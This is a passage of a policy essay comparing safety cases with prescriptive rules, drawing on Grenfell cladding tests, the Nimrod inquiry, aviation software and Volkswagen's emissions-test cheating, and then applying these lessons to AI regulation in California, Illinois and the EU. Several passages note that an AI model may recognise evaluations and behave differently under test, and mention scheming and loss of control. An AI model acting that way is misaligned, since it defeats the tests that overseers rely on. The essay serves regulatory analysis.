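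Arconic also had a worse result. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested the newer panel both as flat sheets riveted to a frame and as shallow folded trays, called cassettes, which hang on hidden rails. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap* reports that the cassette burned ten times as quickly and released seven times as much heat, too poor a result to classify under the new European standards. Arconic kept the product on the market. It obtained a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products, without disclosing the cassette result. In April 2014 Arconic sent this certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, where the panels were cassettes.

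Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* explains that guidance generally barred plastic insulation from tall buildings, but that the large-scale test offered a "backdoor route". Celotex renamed an existing board in 2013 to sell it for high-rises. Its first test wall failed. The second passed, but Moore-Bick and colleagues found that Celotex had put fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards in critical positions in the wall and that the test report omitted them. Celotex then advertised the board as suitable for buildings over 18 metres.

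*Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, published by Designing Buildings, quotes a reply to the findings in which Celotex's management denied having known all this at the time of the fire. The company also cited later independent tests, which it says showed that the wall in its marketing met the criteria. Even if the wall did meet them, the 2014 test was not good evidence that it would.

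A third manufacturer, Kingspan, went furthest beyond what its test results supported. Its one pass, in 2005, was on a wall that was not typical of real buildings. It changed the composition of its insulation the next year and did badly in further tests in 2007 and 2008, but continued to sell the product for tall buildings in general. Inside Housing's *Kingspan used BRE report on failed test* describes how Kingspan based 29 desktop studies on one failed test, without mentioning in any of them that the wall had failed. The laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, had not stopped the test when it should have, and it wrote a report on the test although it did not usually do so for failures.

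The form of the argument let a careful reader of those 29 studies question the comparison between one wall and another, but gave the reader no way to know that the original wall had failed. This is the strongest evidence in either country's history that gaming can continue inside an approved form of argument. It doesn't show that the list made matters worse, since manufacturers might have misused the same tests under any system.

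### Ambiguity, and who can check the experts

After the fire the government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, to review the rules. Hackitt (2018), in *Building a Safer Future*, found that some builders used "the ambiguity of regulations and guidance to game the system". She also found that many people never read the rules or misunderstood them, that nobody was clearly responsible for safety, and that penalties were too small to deter anyone. She called the result a "race to the bottom", the same phrase May had used for New Zealand.

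Hackitt rejected clearer and more detailed rules as the answer to ambiguity for complex buildings. In her view, prescriptive rules can't keep up with changing technology and let people follow instructions without taking responsibility. She wanted the government to set outcomes, name the people responsible for achieving them, and create a regulator with serious powers. She also wanted to stop developers from choosing their own regulator, which New Zealand had begun to allow in 1991.

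Her approach depends on regulators who can judge a complex design. A year before the fire, Spinardi (2016) explained in *Fire safety regulation* why that is difficult. Fire engineers increasingly justify a building with computer models of smoke, heat and crowds, and the officials who approve the design usually know less about the models than the engineers do, which he calls "expertise asymmetry". The software's polished graphics can even hide from officials how little they understand. Spinardi also noted that manufacturers could withhold unfavourable fire-resistance test results.

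Some industries deal with the asymmetry by trusting people instead of checking their work. American aviation regulators appoint industry engineers to assess reliability on their behalf. Building inspectors rarely redo a structural engineer's calculations, because structural engineering is an established profession with agreed qualifications. Spinardi thinks this works in aviation because a crash visibly damages the manufacturer's reputation and new airliners differ only slightly from old ones. Fire engineering has neither advantage. A badly designed fire system can go undetected for a building's whole life, and in Britain anyone could practise as a fire engineer without accreditation.

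### The 2018 ban and the ways around prescriptive rules

Hackitt did not call for a ban on combustible cladding, but the government announced one later in 2018. According to Inside Housing, Kingspan had tried to influence the debate by arranging a large-scale test of a non-combustible wall to show that such walls could also be unsafe. Kingspan, which had an interest in the outcome, was therefore using test evidence to affect which type of rule the government chose, as well as to pass under the existing one.

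The ban covers buildings with a storey more than 18 metres above ground if they contain flats or are hospitals, care homes, student housing or boarding-school dormitories. It applies to new buildings and major alterations. The walls may contain only materials in the top two European fire classes, apart from listed exceptions. The ban also ended the use of desktop studies for these walls, and the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Final Impact Assessment* (2018) counted this among the benefits.

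The ministry expected the ban to cost developers and owners about £29 million a year, roughly 2% of what they would otherwise have spent on the affected work. This estimate was low because an estimated 70% to 85% of projects already used compliant materials. Repairing existing buildings costs far more. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported a government estimate of £16.6 billion for dangerous cladding in England, though that figure also covers buildings between 11 and 18 metres high. The ministry did not put a value on the fires the ban would prevent.

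A ban like this is hard to game by changing the test setup. To reach the second-highest European class, a material tested for its heat content must release less than 3 megajoules per kilogram when it burns completely. Polyethylene releases about 46. Folding a panel differently or moving a sensor can't change that figure, because it is a property of the material.

Builders and manufacturers can still game prescriptive rules. Under England's earlier rules, one way was to choose the easier of two standards. From 2002 the guidance accepted either the national Class 0 or a European class for the surface of a tall building, so a panel that did badly in the European test could still qualify through the national one.

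The rules for a test can also favour the manufacturer. In one European fire test, the laboratory burns three samples and averages the results. If the average is too high, it can burn two more, discard the highest and lowest of the five, and average the rest. Suppose the limit is 120 and the first three samples score 100, 110 and 180. Their average is 130, so the product fails. If the next two score 105 and 115, the laboratory discards the 100 and the 180, the average falls to 110, and the product passes. Discarding extremes is sensible in itself, but the procedure corrects only unlucky results, because the laboratory does not burn the extra samples when a product passes by luck on the first three.

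Builders can also follow the letter of a rule without serving its purpose. From 2006 the guidance required "any insulation product, filler material" and similar items in a tall building's walls to be of limited combustibility. It was unclear whether the plastic core of a cladding panel counted as filler. The Inquiry concluded that it did not, so the strictest rule about materials did not cover the most dangerous material on Grenfell Tower.

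Manufacturers could also try to stretch the exceptions to the 2018 ban. These include window frames, doors, seals, membranes and insulation below ground, which are exempt mostly because no compliant version would do the job. The height limit is easier to exploit, since a block whose top floor is at 17.9 metres can use materials that are illegal at 18.1. Making a building slightly lower to avoid the ban does little for the safety of the people inside.

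A prescriptive rule can also preserve a mistake. The 1965 regulations allowed timber cladding 3/8 inch (9.5 mm) thick on the lower part of a wall, and the 2013 guidance still allowed 9 mm. *Timber cladding* (Abley, 2026), by a technical designer at a building consultancy, argues that using such thin boards on homes stems from a decades-old error. This is one specialist's view, but it shows how a number can outlast the reasoning behind it once everyone is used to following it.

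How well the prescriptive approach worked overall is also unknown. Spinardi notes that annual fire deaths in England fell from more than 700 in the early 1980s to 275 in 2013–14, but he doesn't attribute the fall to the building rules. Prescriptive rules also take more judgement to apply than they seem to. Inspectors often have to decide what a rule means or whether it applies, and developers can dispute those decisions.

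### Safety cases for occupied towers

The Building Safety Act 2022 followed Hackitt's advice for buildings that people already live in. In England it covers residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, of which there are roughly 12,500. The owner or manager, called the accountable person, must assess the risks of fire spreading and structural failure and take all reasonable steps to control them. One accountable person for each building must also write a safety case report. The Building Safety Regulator can call for the report and decides whether to issue a certificate, so the outcome is pass or fail rather than a numerical score.

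Regulations list what the report must cover but don't restrict the form of the argument. The Act instead names who is responsible and makes serious failures a crime, which addresses May's complaint about accountability. For new towers, the regulator is also the building control authority, so developers can no longer choose between the council and a private inspector.

The Act does less to ensure that the evidence is sound. An accountable person often did not build the tower and may have no reliable record of what is in its walls. If the safety case relies on a manufacturer's old test report, any gaming of that test carries over into the case, even if its author is honest. An owner can avoid this by opening up the wall and having a laboratory test what is there, but that is expensive and disruptive.

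It's too early to judge the results. The main duties took effect only in January 2024, and serious tower fires are rare enough that a few years without one would prove little. The regulator can learn something sooner by comparing thousands of reports on similar buildings. If most owners of a certain type of tower report the same weakness, the regulator should look more closely at any report that leaves it out.

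### What carries over to AI safety cases

The easiest lesson to transfer to AI is that developers should not choose their own reviewers. Building developers in New Zealand shopped for lenient approvers without falsifying anything, and a rule that assigns reviewers would stop AI developers from doing the same. Assigning reviewers would not solve the problem Spinardi describes, that reviewers may know less than developers. That problem is probably worse in AI than in fire engineering.

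Arconic reused a test result for one panel to cover another with a different core. An AI developer does something similar when it tests one version of a model and releases a later one, or tests a model alone and deploys it with tools and memory. Google DeepMind openly extended its scheming case to successor models for four months, which is more honest than what Arconic did but also applies results from one system to another. Rules that tie a result to the exact system tested would help, but England had such a rule for walls, and manufacturers ignored it because inspectors and customers rarely checked.

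An official list of argument forms might also gain the status that Approved Document B had. If following the list protected a developer in court, lawyers would advise following it, and developers could give less attention to whether the model was safe. A regulator could reduce this risk by stating that a case in the approved form can still be rejected, and by rejecting some such cases.

The 2018 ban works because heat content is easy to measure and closely related to the danger. It is harder to copy for AI because researchers don't know of any comparable property of a model that predicts whether it will deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Regulators can still set rules for a deployment, such as whether a model has internet access, and a developer would have to change the system to comply. The theory of displacement suggests that some risk would then move to whatever the rule left out,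 as it could to buildings just under 18 metres.

The largest difference between buildings and AI systems is in the feedback from failures. Thousands of similar homes leaked in New Zealand within about a decade, which made the pattern hard to dismiss. Feedback on fire safety in England was slower, as the Grenfell fire happened more than twelve years after Arconic's cassette panels did badly in a 2004 fire test. AI developers release a few models, which differ from one another and are soon out of date, so a flawed safety case could go out of use before anything exposed it. The worst harms that these cases address may also never have happened before, so there would be no past failures to learn from.

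AI systems are easier to test than buildings in one respect. Fire tests use a replica because a laboratory cannot burn a wall in an occupied building, and this allowed Celotex to test a better wall than it sold. A regulator with access to a model's weights can test an identical copy of the model that the public will use, as many times as it likes, without relying on the developer's reports. It would still have to reproduce the tools and safeguards around the model and allow for the possibility that the model recognises the test.

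## Safety cases and prescriptive standards in other industries

Some British industries have used safety cases for decades, but owners of English tower blocks have had to write safety case reports only since 2024. Some of the method's appeal comes from a dispute about detailed rules in factories.

### Why Britain moved away from detailed rules

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. About 1,000 people a year were dying in workplace accidents. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that the committee found nine main groups of statutes, nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and, in England, seven inspectorates spread over five government departments. A new factory regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

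The committee reported in 1972. In Graydon and Holloway's summary, it argued that detailed rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking, so firms missed chances to reduce risks that no rule mentioned. It also argued that rules took so long to make that many were out of date before or soon after they took effect. The committee added that only a sixth of reported factory accidents involved a breach of a particular rule. It concluded that the law concentrated on machinery and ventilation and neglected training, management and attitudes.

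The one-in-six figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a rule about machine guards prevents nearly all accidents with unguarded machines, most of the remaining accidents will come from hazards that no rule covers, and few will involve a breach. The figure could therefore be the same whether the rules work well or miss the main hazards.

The committee's independence is also open to question. Ashton quotes the historian Chris Sirrs, who found in the background papers that the committee adopted much of its sponsoring department's view of the problem. It quickly dismissed the trade unions' argument for more inspectors and higher fines, so it gave little weight to the possibility that the old rules were failing for lack of enforcement.

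Nuclear engineers were already writing safety cases when the Robens committee met, so the history is less direct than Graydon and Holloway's account of safety cases as Britain's response to the committee. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which followed the committee's report, mostly gave employers general duties and did not require an ordinary factory to write a safety case. Offshore oil operators had to write them only after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people, and the rule for military aircraft dates from 2002. The Robens argument is a good reason not to rely on detailed rules alone, but it doesn't cover how a regulator should judge a long argument written by the company it regulates.

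General duties did not stop rules from going out of date either. Employers still wanted practical instructions, so the safety regulator issued approved codes of practice. *Reclaiming health*, a later government-commissioned review, found that some of these codes were out of date and others were too long and technical.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air through a bay with no fire suppression system.

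Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The Nimrod safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to find that danger. Haddon-Cave concluded that a case prepared with proper care would have prevented the accident. He described the production of the actual case as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

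BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave later said in a speech that the work was entirely outsourced to the manufacturer, but that fits only the first two phases. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft were not involved, and few of them knew that the safety case existed.

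BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was in both. Many open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. QinetiQ's representatives signed the work off without reading any of the BAE reports, and the project team signed without reading them carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that this happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

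The project team then had to deal with the hazards that remained open. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had never seen an aircraft wrote long documents about it in back offices, partly to justify their invoices. Serious hazards got no more attention than trivial ones. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, but not whether the case was right. He wanted the armed forces to stop outsourcing the work, involve maintainers and operators, and write shorter documents that their readers could understand. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, because the term "safety case" led them to assume safety.

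According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's presentation *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and rejected four, including the proposed new name. The review led to the Authority's creation in 2010, and the Authority's manual on safety cases includes a chapter of pitfalls taken from the Nimrod case.

### Separating carelessness from gaming

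Haddon-Cave found mostly carelessness or bias. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was poor evidence of safety because much of it came from before the aircraft and its use changed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, and the RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s.

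Pressure from above made the carelessness worse. The review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, describes a target of cutting output costs by 20% in about five years, along with almost continuous reorganisation. The leader of the Nimrod project team had to make these savings while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he gave the safety case less attention than it needed. Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures explain the carelessness but do not excuse it.

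One finding does fit the definition of gaming. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. The company got its work accepted without making the aircraft any safer. This relied on the customer missing the open hazards, which were listed in reports it could have read. The company's incentive also differed from that of an AI developer before a launch, because the Nimrod was already in service and BAE Systems was trying to complete a contract rather than win approval to deploy. Responding to the review, BAE Systems (2009) said it had learnt from the mistakes and regretted the loss of life.

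A rule about the form of the argument would probably not have exposed this. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 about safety cases whose diagrams state the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as support. The step is valid, but a reviewer who doesn't open the log can't tell whether every hazard in it has been closed or 40% are still open.

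A cruder rule could have done more. The ministry could have refused any safety case with an open hazard, and a clerk could have enforced this by counting. But the third phase suggests that the project team might then have closed hazards incorrectly. When it had to close the remaining hazards, it closed H73 by giving it the wrong rating. Haddon-Cave blamed sloppiness, so this is not an example of a team switching from one form of gaming to another. However, a dishonest team could have done the same thing, and the log would have looked complete.

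More clearly dishonest documents can also pass inspection. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who had chaired a public inquiry into a fatal food poisoning outbreak in Wales, compared the Nimrod sign-off with a butcher's food safety plan that passed despite containing untrue statements. Like a safety case, the plan was the company's own account of how it controlled its risks.

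### Leveson's criticism and the replies

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification and regulation, she argued that they invite confirmation bias, because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and give it too much weight. In hazard analysis, by contrast, the engineer looks for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson wanted safety case authors and reviewers to take the same approach throughout. She also objected that supporters had produced very little evidence that safety cases work.

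Nimrod fits her diagnosis, but the bias took effect after the search for hazards. BAE Systems had found the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, but people who believed the aircraft was safe then had to decide how much an unfinished entry mattered. So telling authors to look for ways the system could fail is not enough if nobody has to act on what they find.

Some defenders of safety cases point to Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a proper safety case would have saved the aircraft. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* cites this as evidence that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. Haddon-Cave agrees and calls them invaluable. But a defender of any method can say that it would have worked if people had done it properly. The argument would be stronger if bad safety cases were rare, but Haddon-Cave described the faults as general in the military, and Lord Cullen had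 heard evidence of several of them a few years earlier in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

Another reply is to change what the safety case claims. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised Haddon-Cave that an author should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should say where further work is needed. This lets an honest author report problems, but it does little to encourage an author who needs the reviewer's approval to do so, since admitting to uncontrolled risks would still put that approval in doubt.

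The third reply accepts the criticism and adds a sceptic. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, names confirmation bias as the main worry in evaluating a case and cites the Nimrod inquiry. He recommends searching hard for defeaters and recording each one with its answer. DeepMind's outside reviewers went further and wrote whole counter-cases. This is the most convincing of the three replies, but Nimrod also had an official sceptic. QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice, but its staff did not read the reports. A regulator who requires a challenge therefore also needs proof that somebody made one, such as a list of the objections raised and the changes that resulted.

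### The record of aviation software

Airliner software is the main example of a prescriptive approach that seems to have worked. Its guidelines, DO-178C, set the number of objectives according to how bad a failure of the software would be:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
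| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

One objective, for example, is to ensure that each high-level requirement is accurate, unambiguous and detailed enough, and that the requirements do not conflict. An independent check is one done by someone other than the person who produced the item. Going from Level A to Level B removes only two objectives but twelve independent checks. The committee evidently thought these checks were worth the extra effort when a failure could destroy the aircraft.

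Supporters point to the lack of accidents from badly implemented software, a record that Rushby still accepted in 2016. But he added, about the previous edition of the guidelines, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". There is no comparison group, because every modern airliner went through much the same process. The record could be due to the objectives, the independent checks, experienced engineers or backup systems that mask software faults. Without knowing which of these mattered, nobody can say whether the guidelines will still work when the software or the way it is developed changes. Updating DO-178B to DO-178C took a decade, so Robens's complaint about slow rules also applies here.

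The levels are also hard to explain if the guidelines are read as an implicit argument. If 71 objectives make a compelling case, 26 must make a weaker one, and Rushby has no agreed measure of how much weaker. Level D, for instance, omits the low-level requirements, which removes a step between the high-level requirements and the code.

A developer could game this system by persuading the regulator to classify a failure as "major" instead of "catastrophic", which removes nine objectives and 25 independent checks with no change to the software. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much classification can matter, whatever the motive behind it. In 2018 and 2019, two of these aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after an automatic system, acting on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software met its requirements, but Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unwanted activation in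 normal flight as only "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. A more serious rating would have made it much harder to justify relying on one sensor.

In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US regulator about the system. The deception affected what the regulator required in pilot manuals and training. The software objectives did not address it.

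Rushby thinks one-off assurance cases from individual developers are "likely to be unreliable", because too few people challenge them seriously. He would prefer standards committees to publish their standards as assurance cases, so that many experts examine one argument and developers adapt it.

### Volkswagen and the test a car could recognise

Pollution limits for cars are numerical, outcome-based rules. Regulators can measure the outcome directly, which ought to make the limits hard to game. In the United States, a diesel car could emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the manufacturer could choose how to meet the limit. A laboratory checked compliance by running the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

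In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests. The software checked the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. During a test the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speed follows a known pattern. When the signals matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, which saved fuel and reduced wear on the exhaust system. Emissions then reached up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

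Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions with portable equipment on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would never have revealed it, because a car that detects the test passes every time. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen then offered a software update that did not solve the problem. It confessed only after California's regulator kept testing and threatened not to approve the next year's models.

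The fraud was possible because the test was fixed and published, its conditions never occurred on the road, and the car's computer could distinguish the test from normal driving. An unannounced road test would also have enforced the emissions limit, so the weakness was not in setting an outcome. After the scandal the European Union added tests on public roads, and American officials said they would vary their own tests. Both changes make a test harder to recognise, but they also make its results harder to reproduce. Regulators like fixed tests because they treat every manufacturer identically.

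Truck engine makers had exploited a similar gap in the 1990s. Their engines met the emissions limit in the official test but switched to a setting that used less fuel but polluted more during steady motorway driving, which the test hardly covered. Seven manufacturers agreed in 1998 to a settlement worth more than $1 billion. American regulators had added new tests for truck engines, but their routine tests of diesel cars still missed the same trick. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) compares the two episodes.

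AI developers face a harder version of the problem. Someone at Volkswagen wrote the code that detected the test, so investigators could look for that code and prosecutors for the person responsible. An AI model may learn during training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and there would then be no separate test-detecting code to find.

### When outcome-based rules work

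Coglianese, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, has worked with several colleagues on the conditions under which different kinds of regulation succeed. With Nash and Todd Olmstead he argued in 2003 that outcome-based rules depend on the regulator's ability to define the outcome it wants and to measure it reliably. In the same year he and David Lazer added a third kind, which they called management-based regulation. Here the regulator tells firms to study their own risks, write a plan and follow it. The choice depends on two questions:

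| | Regulator can measure results | Regulator cannot easily measure results |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike** | Prescriptive or outcome-based rules | Prescriptive rules |
| **Firms differ** | Outcome-based rules | Management-based rules |

Safety cases belong in the bottom right-hand cell because nuclear plants and oil platforms differ too much for one rule book, and a regulator can't wait for meltdowns to judge whether a plant is safe. This cell is more accurate than the outcome-based category, where supporters often put safety cases, because the regulator examines the company's account of its own safety.

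The scheme also explains why safety cases are so exposed to gaming. Regulators turn to them when measurement is difficult, and that difficulty also allows a weak plan to pass. Coglianese and Lazer expected the approach to work best where a firm's interests are close to the public's. A food company that poisons its customers loses them, so it has some reason to take its plan seriously. Where those interests diverge, the regulator needs to inspect more closely and have more expertise of its own. An AI developer would suffer from a disaster caused by its model, but it would bear far less than the full harm while keeping all the profit from launching early.

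Frontier AI developers also differ less from one another than chemical plants do, since a few companies train broadly similar models with broadly similar methods. Under this scheme, that similarity is a reason to consider common rules, at least for matters such as security or testing procedures, where a regulator knows what good practice is.

### Accident rates under the two approaches

No existing comparison of accident rates isolates the effect of safety cases. Supporters of the Robens reforms often compare Britain before and after them. HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022) credits the 1974 Act with cutting deaths at work from more than 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to about a tenth of that. This is a fall of roughly 4.5% a year over fifty years.

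Deaths were already falling under the old rules. Sirrs (2015) cites an official fatality rate for factory workers of 17.5 in 1901–10 and 4.5 in 1961–70, a fall of about 2% a year. (The figures appear as deaths per 10,000 workers, but the unit must be 100,000, because 4.5 per 10,000 would mean several thousand factory deaths a year, and only about 1,000 people a year died in all kinds of work.) The faster fall after 1974 may not be due to the reforms. The two series are hard to compare, because one is a rate for factories and the other a count for the whole economy. Whole industries from Robens's day have also disappeared, as Ashton points out, and closing coal mines reduces mining deaths under any law. Many of the old detailed regulations stayed in force for years after the Act, and most workplaces never had to write a safety case.

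Offshore oil gives a more direct comparison. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in 2011 that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The United States then relied mainly on prescriptive rules, while Britain required safety cases. But the European figure also included Norway, which set goals for operators without requiring a British-style safety case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases. The death rates could also reflect differences in the work, the weather or the workforce. The commission found that the United States had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, and suspected that companies were underreporting injuries. These injury figures are therefore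 a poor basis for conclusions about regulation.

The best-designed comparison is Lori Bennear's 2007 study of pollution from about 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Only some states required plants to write pollution prevention plans, and those states adopted the requirement at different times, so she could compare changes within plants. Toxic releases fell more at the plants that had to plan, and the effect lasted up to six years. This is some evidence that making a company analyse its own risks changes what it does, even when the law does not tell it what to put in the plan. However, the plants reported their own releases, and Bennear could measure the outcome only because a separate law required those reports every year. Regulators have no comparable annual data for catastrophic risks.

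## What current AI rules prescribe and what they leave to argument

Most AI rules in force or agreed by December 2026 do not require a safety case. Instead, they require developers to publish a policy, report test results, hire an auditor or, in the European Union, write down why a model's risk is acceptable. A developer that wants to pass without deserving to will focus on whatever a rule leaves open to argument.

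### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set a threshold or name a test for any of them.

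It does define a catastrophe. A model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

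This definition leaves out much of what the cyber template from Goemans and colleagues covers. A criminal who directs an AI system through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside the second kind of incident. The definition also doesn't add up losses across incidents, so a hundred separate attacks costing $20 million each would do $2 billion of damage without any of them counting. A developer can therefore meet the law with a claim that ignores most help to human attackers, and this wouldn't be gaming, because the legislature chose that definition.

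Within that limit, the company sets its own standard and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks probably also rewards vagueness. A promise to "evaluate cyber capabilities before release" is hard to break, while a company that promises to run five named sets of hacking tasks and report the most worrying result breaks its promise if it skips one set.

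SB 53 is stronger on evidence. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that reported only its most reassuring test results could be penalized if the others came to light. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold. Companies must also state how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a model, but they don't have to involve any.

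### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois copied most of SB 53 in July 2026 and added a compulsory audit. The audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the auditor's pay from depending on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the rules. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking.

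According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards, so an auditor could honestly certify that a developer had followed a weak framework to the letter. Haddon-Cave had the same complaint about military auditors, who checked the process and not whether the safety case was right. The audit also strengthens developers' incentive to promise little, since an auditor could find that they had broken any specific promise they made.

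California regulated AI auditors without requiring any audits. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets up a register of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may assess compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they may not review their own earlier work, or staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations.

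The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which the state will designate. Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version required the state to develop minimum standards itself. BSA, a software industry association that opposed the bill, welcomed the removal of that provision in August.

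A developer has one strong reason to buy an audit it doesn't need, which is that SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm from a model. English builders had similar protection when they followed the Approved Documents. A company that wants this protection chooses its own auditor and has no reason to pay for a harder audit than necessary. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors can still worry about next year's contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which quotes her, also reports a comparison with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they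 wanted.

On November 18, Newsom's expert panel recommended that the state set baseline standards and make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel would license auditors and asked the state to consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would prevent companies from choosing their own auditors, as New Zealand's building developers did with their certifiers. None of this is law, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on December 7.

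### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter comes closer to requiring a safety case than any American rule. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must define measurable tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable. Before release they must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies going ahead. The report must name the foreseeable conditions, known in safety cases as defeaters, under which the justification would no longer hold.

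The Code doesn't specify how to build the justification or where to set the tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both the Code and SB 53, shows how one developer uses that freedom. Its second tier for cyber offence includes models that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The third includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI doesn't quantify "reasonably" or "many", and it calls deciding whether a model has reached a tier a "holistic judgment". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation yet because it thinks monitoring after release suits that danger better. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

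Some of OpenAI's choices make its own case harder to pass. It treats a test score as a lower bound on what the model can do, and says it has treated models as dangerous when it couldn't rule the danger out. For biological and chemical weapons, it measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model with rival models already on sale could report a small increase in help every year while the total kept growing.

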